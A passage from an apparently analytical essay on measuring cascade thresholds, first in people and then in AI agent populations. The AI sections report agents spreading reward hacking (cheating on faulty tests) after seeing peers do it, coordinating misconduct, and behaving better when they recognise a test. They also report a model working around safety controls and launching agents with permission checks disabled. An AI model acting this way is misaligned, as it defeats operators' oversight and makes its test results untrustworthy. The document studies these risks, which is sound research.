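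The problem was milder in real data from Twitter. Berry and colleagues followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million users and assumed that people checked on their contacts whenever they tweeted. Among users with at least one contact who had already used the hashtag, about 20% had an uncertain threshold. The share was 9% for those who used the hashtag after one contact had and 34% for those who used it after two had.

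That was enough to leave open, for 19 of the 50 hashtags, whether a second contact made people more likely to join than the first had. Using the top of each person's range suggested that it did, while using the bottom suggested the opposite.

A partial remedy, similar to Dozier's method, is to fit an equation to the people whose thresholds are known exactly and use it to predict everyone else's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error from 3.1–8.1 contacts to 1.15–1.35. Most of the remaining error was individual variation that no equation could have predicted. However, the simulations were a favorable test, because the thresholds depended on a characteristic that the researchers had recorded and their equation had the right form. Even the reduced error is roughly 6 to 11 percentage points in a network where people have 12 to 20 contacts.

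Records of joining also give little information about people who never joined. *Local cascades induced global contagion* estimated thresholds from 89 months of data on who bought credit on Skype, in a network of about 510 million users. The usual method gave buyers an average threshold of 19% of their contacts. The opacity problem probably makes that figure too high for buyers. But fewer than 6% of active users took up the service, and the others may have had much higher thresholds or no interest at all. Leaving them out could make an estimate for all users too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

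Experiments can avoid the opacity problem by controlling how many participating contacts each person sees. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, came close to this in a countrywide experiment that randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Such an experiment can estimate two points on the *response curve*, the probability that a person joins as a function of how many others have joined. It can't reveal any individual's threshold, because each person experiences only one condition. But a forecaster who knew the whole curve, averaged over the population, would not need individual thresholds, because the share who would join at each level is F.

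### Asking people before the event

None of these methods works for a product or protest that doesn't exist yet. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024) instead estimated thresholds from hypothetical choices. Their study, *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

They assume that people weigh what they think of a product against how many of their friends use it. Let R be a person's resistance, meaning how much better they would like the status quo if no friends used the product. Let γ be the extra value the product would have for them if all their friends used it. If that value rises in proportion to the share of friends, then

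threshold = R/γ.

Someone with R = 1 and γ = 4 adopts once 25% of their friends have. If R is negative, the person adopts even if none of their friends have, and if R is greater than γ, the person never adopts.

One experiment asked 296 Americans about policies on carbon capture, and the other asked 300 people about messaging apps. Participants saw 14 or 15 sets of three options and chose one option or none from each. The options differed in features such as cost or video calls, and in the share of the participant's friends who supposedly supported or used them. Tanase and colleagues used these choices to estimate R and γ for each person, which gave a threshold for each person and option.

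They tested the method by leaving out one set at a time and predicting the choice in that set from the choices in the others. The predictions were right 68% of the time for policies and 77% for apps, compared with 25% for guessing. Perfect prediction was not possible because people were not fully consistent. When the policy survey repeated a question, only 77% of participants gave the same answer.

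The results support Granovetter's view that thresholds depend on the situation. For apps, 61% of the estimated thresholds lay between 0 and 100%, meaning that the person's choice depended on their friends. Only 20% of the thresholds for policies lay in that range, so most people would support a given policy, or refuse to, whatever their friends thought. The same participants' thresholds also varied from one policy to another.

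Predicting choices is easier than measuring thresholds, though. If someone's threshold is 25%, an estimate of 40% still correctly predicts that they will join when 76% of their friends have. Tanase and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated participants whose thresholds they knew. The correlation between true and estimated thresholds was always above 0.81 for policies and 0.90 for apps. When they divided the simulated population into groups with very different tastes, the correlations were lower, but still above 0.74 for policies and 0.79 for apps. The simulated participants chose by the same rule that the method assumes, so the estimates are probably less accurate for real people.

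Small errors in γ matter because the threshold is a ratio. If γ is underestimated by 10%, a threshold of 25% becomes 27.8%.

These experiments are also limited in what they can show about the start of a cascade, because the share of friends in each question was always 1%, 23%, 45%, 76% or 98%. In Granovetter's critical population, the outcome depends on who would join when about 6% already have, but no question covered a share between 1% and 23%. The method fills the gap by assuming that influence rises in a straight line as the share of friends grows, which was roughly true for apps. For policies, however, support from 98% of friends was no more persuasive on average than support from 76%.

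Tanase and colleagues did not test their thresholds against a real cascade, and they call doing so an important next step. They simulated campaigns and found that the best ones used estimated thresholds to choose whom to recruit first. But the true thresholds in those simulations came from the same experiments.

### Experiments that set the thresholds

Other researchers have produced cascades in the laboratory and predicted them well. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) put 1,020 people into 54 societies, mostly of 20 people. In each round, participants met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over time, one person after another began to earn more from green. But anyone whose choice differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was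 larger when more of the society was choosing the partner's colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

Andreoni and colleagues calculated each person's threshold from the payoffs:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p.

Here b is the benefit of choosing the preferred colour, p is the maximum penalty, and γ (not the same γ as in the choice experiments) is how many rounds sooner a person thinks change would come if they switched. Someone who expects to make no difference has γ = 0, and their threshold is the society's *tipping threshold*. Once that share has switched, even people who don't believe they can speed up change gain by switching.

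The model predicted that societies would switch to green if the tipping threshold was below 35% and stay with blue if it was much higher. It was right for 96% of the societies.

This is strong evidence that threshold models can predict real decisions, but it does not show that anyone can measure thresholds precisely. The experimenters set b and p themselves and assumed a distribution for γ. They also chose tipping thresholds of 23%, 30% and 43%, none very close to the predicted border.

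The margins were probably wide. Suppose everyone already prefers green and γ is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of one round, as in one of the paper's predictions. With a tipping threshold of 43%, b/p is 0.14, so individual thresholds have a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 7 points. Almost nobody would switch before anyone else, and the margin is about 20 points. With a tipping threshold of 30%, individual thresholds have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and about 31% of people would switch before anyone else. A rough idea of people's beliefs is enough to predict both outcomes.

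Some societies chose their own penalties and set them so high that the old norm survived after it had stopped benefiting anyone. Their thresholds therefore depended on earlier decisions that an outsider would also have had to predict.

An earlier experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point for whole groups. The members of ten groups first settled on a shared name for an object. The researchers then added a committed minority to each group that always used a different name. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), these minorities made up 15% to 35% of their groups. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) puts the critical size at around 25%, above which the whole group adopted the minority's name.

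That figure describes a group, so we cannot infer its members' thresholds from it. It also varies with incentives. In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, a higher benefit lowered the tipping threshold from 43% to 30%, and a smaller penalty lowered it from 43% to 23%.

### When people hide what they would do

Participants in these experiments had little reason to lie, but people living under a repressive government often have good reason to. The economist Timur Kuran argued that this makes revolutions especially hard to foresee. In his main example, the Iranian revolution of 1978–79, neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah's government to fall, and its collapse surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile.

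Kuran's explanation is that people who oppose a government in private may support it in public, which he calls *preference falsification*. Each person stops pretending once public opposition reaches their threshold. Since people hide their private views, nobody can see how many are close to their thresholds, and a minor event can set off a cascade in a country that looked stable. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), Kuran concluded that such surprises will continue. He made the same argument after the Arab Spring began, in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate, 2011).

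In a survey, this kind of concealment would act as a shared bias. Suppose thresholds have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 15 points, so nearly everyone would join an uprising. If everyone overstates their threshold by five points, the recorded mean is 30%, and the forecaster predicts that the uprising will stop at about 4%.

Asking people after a revolution may not help, because they then have a reason to lie in the other direction. If the revolution succeeded, former supporters of the old government may claim they always opposed that government. Kuran thought this was one reason revolutions that nobody predicted can seem inevitable in hindsight.

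His article was part of a symposium on prediction in the May 1995 issue of the *American Journal of Sociology*. The sociologist Randall Collins was more optimistic, arguing that sociologists can predict even very large events if they have a well-tested theory and know the starting conditions. In 1980 he had used a theory of geopolitics to forecast the decline of Soviet power, mainly because the country was overextended and had enemies on several sides. Charles Tilly doubted that revolutions follow any single general model and thought researchers should look for smaller causes that recur in different combinations.

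Collins and Kuran were mostly answering different questions. Collins predicted that Soviet power would weaken over several decades, which is a forecast that a population is drifting towards a critical point. He did not predict the month in which people would fill the streets. Kuran argued that forecasts of that kind fail because they depend on hidden thresholds. The French sociologist François Chazel partly accepted the case for unpredictability, because too much remains uncertain about whether people will actually mobilise.

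Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, raised a more basic objection to Kuran's theory. Before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their opposition looks the same as a nation of contented citizens, so observers can diagnose preference falsification only afterwards. This weakens preference falsification as an explanation of any particular revolution, but it confirms Kuran's point that forecasters can't tell the two nations apart in time.

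Slee also questions the assumption in most cascade models that larger protests are safer. The protest in Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it grew. Granovetter had allowed for this with the example of a cautious person who joins a riot when half the crowd has joined but leaves at 90%, fearing a crackdown. A single threshold can't describe such a person, so the forecaster would have to measure how the person responds at every level of participation.

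### Is this precise enough?

For comparison, the table gives the lowest correlation between true and estimated thresholds that still gives the right forecast for Granovetter's normally distributed populations, assuming a very large sample and no shared bias. Random errors widen the distribution of estimated thresholds and can create a false alarm. Regression equations narrow it and can hide a real cascade, as can the method of Tanase and colleagues, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

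| True standard deviation | True outcome | Errors that could mislead | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stops at 0.8% | Widening | 0.82 |
| 12.0 | Stops at 4% | Widening | 0.98 |
| 12.4 | Nearly everyone joins | Narrowing | 0.99 |
| 15 | Nearly everyone joins | Narrowing | 0.82 |

The correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 that Tanase and colleagues found in their main simulations are about high enough for the first and last populations, but much too low for the two near the critical point. They may also overstate the method's accuracy for any one product, because they combine many products, and some products appeal to nearly everyone more than others do.

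Their samples were also small for this purpose. Even if 300 people's thresholds were measured perfectly, the estimated curve could be off by nearly 8 points at some level of participation (the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound at 95% confidence). That is accurate enough for populations like those in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, whose margins are about 20 points or more. The populations in the first and last rows have margins of about 4 points, so they would need a more accurate estimate unless the forecaster knows the shape of the distribution.

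Asking a better question would help more than slightly enlarging the sample. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the curve is furthest below the 45-degree line at 8.4% participation, where only 4.8% of people are willing to join. Asking 300 people whether they would join at that level would usually be enough to show that the cascade stops, provided they answered accurately.

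## What is an AI system's threshold, and how precisely can tests locate it?

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks, often alongside other agents. An agent that sees others breaking their instructions may do the same. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents run by OpenAI coordinated misconduct through a shared message board that year. Some agents refused to take part, but *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that hesitation very rarely changed what an agent did. In a large group, each agent might stop cooperating with its operator only once enough others had. A forecaster would need to know the agents' thresholds to predict how far that would spread.

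### From response curve to threshold

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same system in the same situation may join on one run and not on the next. Its threshold is the level of participation at which its probability of joining reaches 50%, as in Macy and Evtushenko's logistic rule.

An AI system's threshold is occasionally written down. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a strategy, coded as a short computer program, for a game about contributing to a common good. The program cooperates at first and stops after any round in which fewer than half the players cooperated. The code therefore shows exactly where the threshold is. With 100 players, the program stops once 51 others have failed to cooperate in a round. A language model's own threshold is not written down, so testers have to infer it from behaviour.

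Some systems have no single threshold. Their curves may stay below 50% at every level, start above it, or cross it more than once. A forecaster then has to use the whole curve.

### How an AI system learns that others have joined

A person in a square can see the crowd, but a language model has only its input. That input might show that thirty others have joined through a number in a sentence, a list of names and choices, a series of chat messages or a shared file of other agents' work. These formats can have different effects even when the number is the same.

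A model that conforms may not be responding to the other participants. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small open models on questions from seven test sets. After a model had answered correctly, they inserted six lines that all gave the same wrong answer and asked again. When the lines named no speaker, the models abandoned their correct answers 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. The rate was 57.4% when the lines were attributed to six numbered people and 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors.

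Much of what looks like a response to six people may therefore be a response to repeated text. A tester can measure how much by running the same text without the participants.

### What testers can do with AI that they cannot do with people

Testers can put an AI system in the same situation thousands of times, resetting it before each run and changing only the reported number of participants. This avoids several problems with measuring people. Testers can ask about levels of participation that have never occurred, and they know exactly what information the system had before it decided. Because the system does not remember earlier runs, they can also measure its behavioural noise directly, instead of confusing it with measurement error.

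*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way. The models chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all chosen a different word. Each model answered each question 100 times under each condition.

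When the other participants gave a word the model sometimes chose unprompted, one participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Most of the increase came from the first five. With ten participants, the average increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But when the word would have largely changed the sentence's meaning, even ten participants had almost no effect. A model can therefore have a low threshold for one answer and a threshold above ten participants for another.

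### Tipping points in groups of language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) measured the tipping points of whole groups in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They paired agents at random and had each pick a letter. Agents gained points if their letters matched, lost points if they did not, and could see the results of their last few rounds. Groups of 24 agents settled on a shared letter with all four models tested, in up to 40 runs per model.

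The researchers then started groups of 24 or 48 agents on one of two letters and added agents that always used the other. These committed agents act as instigators, except that they never switch letters. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% for one model (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for another. Groups running a third model abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Each agent in a group of 24 is about 4% of the group, so such experiments can locate a tipping point only roughly.

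Critics objected that the models might be repeating patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that groups favoured particular letters even when individual agents had no initial preference. A forecaster can use a measured tipping point whatever its origin, but a pattern learned from naming games may not carry over to other choices.

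*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to every pairing of eight conventions in four open models, using a mathematical model of large populations that was checked against simulations. For one pair in a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% of the population was enough to replace the first convention with the second, but the reverse change required more than 63%. In another pair, one convention replaced the other on its own, and no committed group could reverse the change.

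A group too small to replace a convention directly could sometimes do it in two steps, by first moving the population to a third convention and then from there to the one it wanted. A tester who measured only the direct route would overestimate how stable the original convention was.

These tipping points describe groups, so they do not give the thresholds of individual agents. They can also depend on group size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that outcomes change irregularly with group size but match the predictions of a deterministic model above a critical size.

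### Measured response curves

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured response curves for ten models in groups of 50. Each agent saw a list of the others' current choices between two equivalent options, and then made its own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did the same for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as cats or dogs and gun control or gun rights. If x is the share of agents that support the first opinion, the probability that an agent chooses it is approximately

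p = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(2x − 1 + h))].

Here h is the model's bias towards the first opinion, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. This is the same S-shaped curve that Macy and Evtushenko used, with different symbols. The threshold is (1 − h)/2, so a model with h = 0.5 has a threshold of 25%. Near the threshold, each extra percentage point of participation raises the joining rate by about β points. Macy and Evtushenko's usual setting, m = 0.2, corresponds to β = 5.

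The fitted values of β and h also predicted how groups behaved. For more than 60% of opinion pairs, groups running Gemma 3 27B could remain stuck on the opinion they would not have chosen if they had started evenly split. Simulations with 20 pairs per model supported the predicted boundary between groups that stay stuck and groups that recover.

One curve may not be enough for a network of agents. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model whether it would share a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. They ran 200 queries for each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post, for up to 155 accounts followed, or about two million queries per post.

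The threshold varied with an agent's number of contacts, both as a share of those contacts and as a number of sharers. It was 28–34% for agents with 20 contacts (about six or seven sharers) but 8–12% for agents with 152 contacts (about 12 to 18 sharers). The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time. For the other three posts, the figure was at most 23%.

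In these simulations, sharing was permanent, and an agent that declined decided again each time another contact shared. Let f(j) be the probability that an agent shares when j contacts have. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m) = 1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(m)].

If each agent that hasn't yet shared has a 10% chance of sharing at each of the first five steps, 41% of agents will have shared by the fifth. The agents behave as if each had drawn a fixed threshold from the distribution F before the cascade began. Repeated tests of one system can therefore provide the threshold distribution used in Granovetter's model.

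Baumann and Starnini used the measured curves to predict cascades among 1,000 agents. The predictions closely matched full simulations, including the tipping points, although two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. When the researchers instead averaged the curves over agents with different numbers of contacts, one forecast of final participation was wrong by as much as 50 percentage points.

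An agent's response can depend on who has joined as well as how many. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) used four models to simulate about 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents. A fitted model of bias and social pressure predicted how opinions would change on questions not used to fit it. In mathematics problems, agents with the correct answer influenced others more than agents with the wrong one, so a response curve based only on how many agents held each answer would have missed part of the effect.

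### When joining means breaking a rule

Most of these experiments study harmless choices, such as which letter to use or which word fits a sentence. None measures whether an agent would stop cooperating with its operators. The closest evidence comes from experiments on cheating at programming tasks.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write code for a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record of teammates' work that included cheats marked as accepted. The table shows how often agents cheated, with 78 agents in each cell.

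| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For the first two models, the threshold is clearly one teammate. It is probably one for GPT-5.6 Terra too, but the standard error of the 58% figure is nearly 6 points, so its true threshold could be two or three.

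Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Its threshold for cheating may be too high to be reached, but the results are also consistent with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5% (at 95% confidence). Even a low rate matters in a large population, where a few agents that join early can start a cascade. If a tester sees no cheating in n runs, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no cheating.

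A second experiment, reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It put 1,260 agents running seven models into 420 teams and gave them similar impossible tasks. In some teams, a scripted teammate posted that it had cheated and that everyone did. This raised the cheating rate from 62.9% to only 66.2%, while a message from an honest teammate lowered it to 55.7%.

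The averages understate the effect because they include models that always or never cheated, which a teammate's message could not change. Ozer and colleagues estimate that the cheating message nearly doubled the odds of cheating (an odds ratio of 1.96). That would raise the cheating rate from 50% to 66%, but from 98% only to 99%.

The form of the evidence probably matters too. Vaid's agents saw working code that an automated check had accepted, while Ozer and colleagues' agents read only a chat message. The two studies also used different tasks. When Vaid added a chat message in which the cheater endorsed the cheat, cheating did not increase.

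*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that the strength of social pressure made no measurable difference across eight models. Agents followed a stated norm 80–88% of the time, whether a few people had mentioned it casually or an executive had ordered it. If a response curve is this flat, testers will not find a threshold however many runs they use.

### How many runs are needed?

If a system joins with probability p, the standard error of the joining rate measured in n runs is

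√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 runs near a 50% joining rate, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Dividing this by the slope of the response curve gives the standard error of the threshold. If the joining rate rises 5 points for each additional percentage point of participants, the threshold's standard error is 1.6/5, or about 0.3 percentage points.

| Runs near the threshold | Standard error of joining rate | Error in threshold, slope of 5 | Error in threshold, slope of 2 |
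|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.0 point | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 0.03 points | 0.08 points |

Testers don't know in advance where the threshold is, so they have to try several participation levels. Suppose the threshold is 25% and the curve is logistic with a slope of 5. Dividing 1,000 runs equally among 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% locates the threshold with an error of about 0.4 points, only slightly worse than doing every run at 25%. This spread also measures the slope to within about 6%.

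This precision is useful only in large groups. In a team of ten, each participant is 10% of the total, so the tester only needs to find the number of participants at which the joining rate passes 50%.

Errors of 0.3 points are small enough for most forecasts about a large population. In Granovetter's population with a standard deviation of 12.0 points, the forecast holds despite independent errors of up to 2.3 points in people's thresholds. If sampling error were the only problem, testers could measure AI systems' thresholds far more precisely than anyone has measured people's.

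### How far wording and context move the threshold

Changing the wording, the order of information or some other part of the context can change the joining rate by much more than the sampling error.

| Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording each repeated wrong answer (Hu and Qu) | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Attributing the answers to experts instead of nobody (Hu and Qu) | 66.5% | 79.4% |
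| Reversing the order of two remembered rounds (Flint Ashery and colleagues) | 55% | 85% |
| Adding a line that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance (Vaid) | 96% | 68% |
| Adding a note that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1 (Vaid) | 86% | 44% |

Paraphrasing had almost no effect in Hu and Qu's experiment. The larger changes in the table mostly gave the model new information, such as whether a cheat was still acceptable, so some of them may be reasonable responses to a different situation. The effect of the order of remembered rounds is harder to explain this way, because in both cases the agent had failed to match its partner twice, once with each letter, and only the order of the failures differed.

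De Marzo and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly in their 2026 experiments. They introduced the same list of opinions in five ways, for instance as a survey or as a group discussion. The curve was S-shaped every time, but β and h changed. They concluded that, for some opinion pairs, the wording could determine whether a group could become stuck on the opinion it would otherwise reject.

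The length of the list also matters. In the 2024 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, most models followed the majority less strongly in larger groups. In the 2026 experiments, which used mostly newer models, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, but the bias h tended to shrink. A smaller bias moves the threshold closer to 50%, so a threshold measured in a group of 20 may be wrong for a group of 500.

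Suppose a change in wording raises the joining rate by 10 percentage points near the threshold. With a slope of 5, the threshold would fall by 10/5, or 2 percentage points. That shift is more than six times the sampling error from 1,000 runs. With a slope of 2, the threshold would fall by 5 points.

If the tester measures all the systems in a population with the same wording, the error is a shared bias that more runs cannot remove. The limit for such a bias in Granovetter's population with a standard deviation of 12.0 was 0.34 points.

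Testers can spread their runs over several wordings instead. Suppose that thresholds vary between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A tester who uses 1,000 runs on one wording will estimate the average threshold with an error of about 2 points. Splitting the same 1,000 runs equally among 20 wordings reduces the error to about 0.55 points. But if all the agents will read the same message, the forecaster needs the threshold for that message, which could easily differ from the average by 2 points.

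## Would a threshold measured in a test hold in a real event?

Testers can estimate an AI system's average threshold to within about half a percentage point if they spread their runs over enough wordings. But that estimate describes the system's behavior in tests, and the system may behave differently in a real event, either because it believes something different about its situation or because the situation is unlike any that the testers tried. More runs of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for this difference.

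### When a model recognises the test

Language models sometimes work out that they are in a test. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an early case in which a model recognised the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. Recognising a test matters for a measured threshold only if it changes whether the model joins.

Anthropic looks for such changes in its behavioural audits, in which one AI model runs another through thousands of simulated scenarios. An investigator model examines the tested model's internal activity, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator linked the tested model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. A LessWrong writer, cheema (2026), collected the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

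| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed behaviour, in either direction or size. A forecaster needs both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that the direction varies. In some transcripts, the model's internal activity indicated that it took the situation for a test and behaved well. In others it apparently thought the same and broke the rules anyway. Most of these transcripts came from a set that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they do not show how common each response is.

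An outside experiment gives one estimate of the size of this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task they could cheat on, with and without a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models in its title as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Fable 5.2's drop and the 43% in the table concern one model. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used one task. The 34% may also understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't recognise a test, because it could have recognised this one in some runs without the extra line.

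An effect of this size would badly distort a threshold. Suppose that an AI system has a threshold of 25% and a logistic response curve with a slope of 5. It recognises the test in 43% of runs, and in those runs it joins a fifth as often as it otherwise would. The testers then record about 66% of the true joining rate at every level of participation. The recorded rate reaches 50% when 30.8% of agents have joined, so the recorded threshold is almost six points too high. If the system recognised the test in more than about 63% of runs, the recorded rate would never reach 50%, and the testers would find no threshold.

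Every copy of the system has the same tendency, so this is a shared bias, and one that can hide a real cascade.

How often models recognize a test probably depends on the reported participation too. A report that 40% of agents have turned against their operators is harder to believe than a report that 2% have. If models treat the less believable report as a test and hold back, the recorded curve will be too low mainly at high participation, and flatter than the true one.

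Testers could discard the runs in which the model seems to recognise the test. That works only if the remaining runs are as tempting as the discarded ones. They may not be, because an obvious opportunity to break a rule is likely to make a scenario both more tempting and easier to recognise as a test.

### When behaviour does not carry over

A model can take a test seriously and still act differently in a new situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways to behave better. Training on cases that resembled a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, and cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

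Some training carries over to new situations, but developers cannot rely on this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Suppose a developer finds that its agents start cheating once 10% of their teammates have, and trains them on similar scenarios until the measured threshold is 60%. The threshold for a different kind of misconduct might still be 10%. In that case, the training would have made the test less informative without making the population much safer. A forecaster therefore needs scenarios that the developer never used in training.

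peralice found a possible example of poor transfer in Fable 5.2. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice concluded that the two models probably exploit weak scoring about equally often. The difference in scores may mostly reflect how well Fable 5.2 recognises a certain kind of test.

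Testers can estimate the transfer error by setting aside all scenarios of one kind, such as those about cheating at programming, and using the remaining scenarios to predict the threshold in them. If such predictions are typically wrong by five points, the forecaster should expect an error of at least five points in a real event, because a real event is likely to differ from the tests more than the tests differ from one another.

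Current tests are weak on cascades. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions on Mythos 5.1, but one investigator model played all the other agents, and the company acknowledges that this may not reproduce how agents interact. It also lists very long sessions and languages other than English among the audit's blind spots.

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, and found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched other agents with their permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no separate aim. Such records can show how often agents act when few or no others have. But until a large cascade happens, they can't show how agents respond when 10% or 40% of the others have joined.

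### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Even a test that perfectly matched real use could miss the instigators. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions once in 100,000 runs when no other agent has done so, but nearly always does once it has seen one other agent do it. A test with 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of finding no instigator. A population of a million such agents would contain about ten, and if every agent could see what one instigator did, nearly all of them would follow.

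Rare instigators matter much less when agents wait for a larger share of the population. In Granovetter's population with a standard deviation of 12.0 points, the margin is 0.34 points. Missing one instigator per 1,000 agents makes F at most 0.1 points too low, which is less than the margin, so the forecast that the cascade stops is still right.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments for behaviour that one rare case can set off. Because a small test may contain no failures to count, it estimates the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, and studies how quickly the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

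To do this, they convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the theory of extreme values suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

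ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 1% chance of making an agent join, and one in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance. Then −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.00, which is a factor of 0.65. Multiplying by 0.65 again for each further tenfold increase in n gives the forecast.

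| One prompt in | −ln p | Chance of joining is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.27 | 28% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 44% | Forecast |

The last row is sensitive to small differences in the test results. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 had been 4% instead of 5%, the forecast for one in a million would be 33%.

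### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions that gave a model chances to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. For the multiple-choice questions, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that assigned the model different jobs and personalities. They compared their method with a simpler one that assumes the scores are normally distributed. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

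| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful answer to any prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts that often produce a harmful answer | Factor of 6–7 | Factor of 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12,600 |

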